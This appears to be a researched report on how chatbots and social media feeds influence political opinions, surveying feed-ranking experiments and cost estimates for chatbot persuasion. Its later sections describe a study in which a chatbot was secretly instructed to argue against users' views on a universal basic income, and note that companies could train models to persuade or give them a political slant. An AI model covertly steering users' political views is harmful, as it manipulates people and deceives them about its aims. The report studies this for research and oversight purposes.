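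The researchers concluded that traditional methods are easier to scale because each voter must agree to talk to a chatbot. Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, so persuading at that price would win at most about 5,500 votes. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the advertisement that offered $1, but only 73 of them (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot, which is close to the 1% in the invented campaign. Showing the advertisement to 130 million adults would therefore win the votes of about 57,000 of them (0.04%).

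A month of YouTube advertising could reach an estimated 42 million viewers, who have to sit through the advertisement before their video starts. Under the researchers' pessimistic assumption, it would win 21,000 votes, about the same share of viewers as the Meta advertisement. Under the experts' median answer, it would win about 294,000. The claim that traditional methods scale better therefore also depends on how much of its effect advertising loses outside an experiment, although a video advertisement has the advantage that viewers don't have to agree to a conversation.

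### Field experiments on social media feeds

Recommender systems are the closest comparison to chatbots for which large field experiments exist. Both are personalised products that people use every day, often for years. Researchers have changed what recommender systems showed people and measured how much people used them and what their political views were.

In the largest of these projects, academics worked with Meta during the 2020 American election. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a feed that showed the newest posts first instead of the usual ranking. Over three months, these users spent much less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of political content, but their political attitudes did not detectably change.

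The experiment is a weaker test of ranking than it seems, because a chronological feed has its own faults. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* points out that the chronological feed also made people like their feeds less and see more untrustworthy content. If the usual ranking made some people's politics more hostile but the chronological feed exposed them to more misinformation, the two effects could partly cancel out.

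Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a website that looked like YouTube and used real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In three of their four experiments, people watched a first video and then chose up to four more from sets of recommendations. Some people got sets in which three of every four videos took the same side as the one they had just watched, while others got evenly balanced sets.

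Compared with balanced recommendations, the slanted ones raised the share of videos watched that agreed with the viewer's own views by 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 among conservatives. The slant also lengthened viewing by 7.3 minutes in one group of moderates and shortened it by 4.9 minutes in another, when the average session lasted 23 minutes. But it had almost no effect on opinions about the two policies. The only clear changes were 3 and 5 points out of 100, both in the same experiment.

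The method could detect persuasion, because moderates' opinions did depend on which side the first video took. In the fourth experiment, the researchers showed some people a fixed series of increasingly extreme videos and again found little sign of radicalisation. This was a stronger treatment than ordinary viewing, because the real YouTube recommendations they collected did not become more extreme in this way.

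### Two experiments on X that found political effects

The experiments on Facebook and YouTube changed the order of posts or the balance between political sides. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) instead targeted posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or support for undemocratic practices. Their browser extension used a language model to identify these posts in each person's X feed. The extension then moved the posts down in some people's feeds and added more of them to other people's, using posts from other participants' feeds. The experiment involved 1,256 Americans and ran for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, with the feed unchanged for the first three.

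After a week, people who saw fewer such posts felt 2.1 points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt 2.5 points colder. At the long-term rate of change in American politics, a shift of either size would take about three years. The posts also affected how angry and sad people felt while scrolling, but this effect had disappeared when they answered questions after the experiment.

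The evidence on use is less consistent. An earlier version of the study, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), reports no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. But The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that people with less hostile feeds spent less time on X and liked fewer posts. If The Decoder's account is right, a platform that judged less hostile feeds by engagement alone would reject them.

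In a comment published by Science Media Centre Spain, an expert warns against generalising from the size of the effects, because the participants already saw a lot of political content and the campaign was at its most heated. The experiment also doesn't show how long the change in feelings lasted.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to either X's ranked feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in the summer of 2023. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the experiment could show the effect of switching the algorithm on among these users and of switching it off among the rest.

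Switching the ranking algorithm on increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, people who switched to the ranked feed were 7.4 percentage points more likely to have a negative view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, and 5.5 percentage points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Their party loyalty and feelings about the two parties did not change. Switching the algorithm off had no clear effect on engagement or on any of these opinions.

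The difference seems to come partly from whom people followed. The algorithm showed people posts by conservative activists, and some people began to follow them. Among people who had started with the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the ranked feed followed a conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who did not switch. A chronological feed shows posts from all the accounts a person follows, so people who followed these activists still see their posts after switching the algorithm off.

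Another possible explanation is that people who had deliberately chosen a chronological feed respond differently from people who had kept the default. Gauthier and colleagues found the same pattern after adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but they could not adjust for personality. The effects also seem to come mainly from Republicans and independents, who were probably already more open to conservative posts.

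| Experiment | Participants | Duration | Effect on use | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues: chronological feed | Facebook and Instagram users | Three months | Much less time spent | None detected |
| Liu and colleagues: slanted video recommendations | 8,883 in four experiments | 23 minutes on average | Different videos, mixed effects on time | Few and small |
| Piccardi and colleagues: fewer or more hostile posts | 1,256 | Seven days of changed feeds | Versions of the study differ | Just over 2 points out of 100 |
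| Gauthier and colleagues: algorithm switched on | 1,206 | Seven weeks | Up 0.14 standard deviations | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative |
| Gauthier and colleagues: algorithm switched off | 3,759 | Seven weeks | No clear change | None detected |

Together, the experiments show that recommender systems change what people see and do on a platform more reliably than they change people's politics. But the systems do sometimes affect people's politics, depending on what they promote and which attitudes researchers measure.

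### Why weeks cannot settle what happens over years

Gauthier and colleagues' results suggest that an experiment can find no effect from turning off a ranked feed even when the feed has influenced its users. If someone has used a ranked feed for five years, their opinions and the accounts they follow already reflect its influence, and most of that influence remains after two months on a chronological feed. Similarly, someone who has relied on one chatbot for news since 2023 might keep the same beliefs long after a researcher switched them to a neutral chatbot.

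A study's results also depend on which attitudes it measures. Tech Policy Press argues that short-term changes to a product rarely shift stable attitudes in surveys. Most adults have known for years which party they dislike, but in 2023 many had probably not settled on a view of the investigations into Trump. A study that asks only about parties could therefore miss changes that a study of current events would find.

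Effects that are too small to detect in a month might also add up, by an amount that depends on how quickly they fade. Suppose a chatbot moves someone's opinion by one point every month, and 40% of the accumulated change remains a month later. The total levels off at about 1.7 points (1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + …), however many years the person keeps using the chatbot.

If each conversation's effect instead fell to 40% after one month and then settled at 15%, roughly the share left in the longer follow-up, the total after 24 monthly conversations would be 1 + 0.4 + 22 × 0.15 = 4.7 points, and it would still be growing. Researchers would see the same result after one month in both cases, so they would need a much longer study to tell them apart. The second calculation probably overstates the build-up, because the twentieth conversation about a subject is unlikely to change an opinion as much as the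 first.

Experiments on individuals also leave everyone else's product unchanged. A person with a chronological feed still talks to friends who have the ranked one and votes for politicians who write posts that suit the algorithm. If a product influences people mainly by changing what their society talks about, both groups in the experiment will be affected, and comparing them will show little of the effect.

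These reasons leave the question open, but they are not evidence that large effects exist. Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out effects from long exposure or on small, vulnerable groups. Their results are evidence against the claim that a single evening of slanted recommendations changes many people's opinions.

### How a chatbot differs from a feed

Each exposure to a chatbot may be more persuasive than each exposure to a feed, because a chatbot writes its own text and can answer the user's objections, while a feed can only choose among posts that other people have written. But a feed has far more opportunities to show people political content. In Gauthier and colleagues' data, about half of the posts in X's ranked feed were political. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis which found that 5.75% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 touched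 on politics, public policy or social issues. X is unusually political, but even a much less political feed shows such posts to people who didn't ask for them.

Users may also notice bias more easily in a chatbot than in a social media feed. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, 74% of participants, including those in the control groups, noticed no effect of the browser extension on their experience of X. A chatbot generally has to mention a policy to promote it, and outside auditors can ask it the same question many times to see whether its answers have changed. A chatbot could still influence people by leaving things out, which is harder to notice.

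A feed's influence can last through the accounts people follow. A chatbot has no direct equivalent, although its saved notes and the user's habit of consulting it may prolong its influence in a similar way.

Outside researchers have difficulty studying either product. NYU's CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) notes that experiments on a platform's features generally need the company's cooperation, which researchers rarely get. Piccardi and colleagues avoided needing it by using a browser extension, and Velez and colleagues by building their own chatbot.

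### A persuasive chatbot in everyday use

Velez and colleagues recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use a chatbot with web search, voice conversation and most of the other features of a commercial product. The main experiment had 3,160 participants and took place in August and September 2026. For eight weeks, the researchers instructed one group's chatbot to argue against the user's opinion of a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever it could do so naturally in conversation. The other participants used the same chatbot without these instructions. At the end, some of this second group had one conversation in which a chatbot argued openly against their view.

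The covert arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.07), compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. The open conversation also shifted the estimated vote on a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points. The covert arguments shifted it by 1 point, which could easily be due to chance (−1.6 to 3.7).

This experiment measured quantities that are usually guessed, though only for one chatbot and one policy. Being in the covert group made participants 51 percentage points more likely to have at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its side. If only those conversations mattered, the effect on the people they reached was 0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations. Limited reach therefore halved the effect, but even among the people it reached, the covert chatbot had about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

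Fading may explain part of that gap. Among people who had an opportunity for such a conversation in the day before the final survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14. This suggests that about half of the effect had faded by the time the average participant answered. The formula would then give roughly 0.51 × 0.14 × 0.5 ≈ 0.036, close to the measured result. But the 0.14 is uncertain (roughly 0.04 to 0.24), and people who had recently talked about money or work may differ from the other participants.

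The remaining difference, between 0.14 and 0.36, is probably because the chatbot said less about a basic income in the covert conversations. The sentences that mentioned it totalled 54 words in a typical covert conversation and 212 in a typical open one. When the researchers gave the chatbot similar instructions about social media and paid people to discuss that subject, its effect was 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later.

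Hearing these brief remarks more often made no clear difference. Participants whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings later heard an average of 1.87 arguments, compared with 0.78 for those with the fewest, but their opinions did not change more.

The experiment resembles ordinary use more closely than a survey does, but participants were paid to have at least ten conversations a week and knew that they were in a study. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had come across the subject, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to the home page. By the end, 60% had. Without these changes, reaching that figure would have taken about 11 more weeks.

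Other features of the experiment may have made the effect smaller than a determined company could achieve. The researchers used only a system prompt, without training the model to persuade, and told the chatbot to mention the policy at most once per conversation. A company could also give a chatbot a general political slant, which would affect answers on many subjects but give auditors more chances to detect it.

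If the 1 pp estimate is right and half of all adults used such a chatbot, support for the policy would change by about 0.5 pp across the population, or less if the effect faded further. That is a larger change than in the invented example, but it assumes that every user's chatbot had the same instructions. In practice, all the major companies would have to promote the same side.

### What records of real conversations show

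Logs from commercial chatbots record what people chose to talk about, which avoids the problem of paid participants. Anthropic analysed 250,000 American conversations with Claude held about six weeks before the midterm elections. Of these, 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a recommendation on how to vote.

Even a small share of conversations can involve many people over time. Someone who had ten conversations a week for eight weeks would have about a 34% chance of discussing elections at least once, if such conversations were spread evenly across users. The true share of users who discuss elections is probably lower, because some people talk about politics far more than others. For voting recommendations, the same calculation gives less than 1%.

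Companies can't tell from chat logs whether a conversation changed anyone's vote. A person may ask which candidate to support after making up their mind, or ignore the answer. Claude users may also differ from ChatGPT users, so findings from one group may not apply to the other. The findings also depend on how the company classifies conversations. It may not count a question about the price of eggs as political, although the answer could blame the government.

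There is evidence from unpaid users for some other outcomes. Chai and Meta measured how changes to their chatbots affected use, and online shops' records show what people bought after clicking on ChatGPT's advertisements. Chen, Kalla, Le and their co-authors had 55 conversations with unpaid volunteers from Meta, but used these conversations to estimate costs and did not measure whether opinions changed.

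A chatbot company could fill this gap with the kind of test it already uses for new features. It could give randomly chosen users versions that differ slightly in how they discuss a policy, then survey a sample from each group some months later, including people who had never raised the subject. This would measure how many people the chatbot reached, how much it changed their views and whether the change lasted. Because the test would involve influencing people's political opinions, the company would need their informed consent, and those who agreed might be more alert to persuasion than ordinary users.
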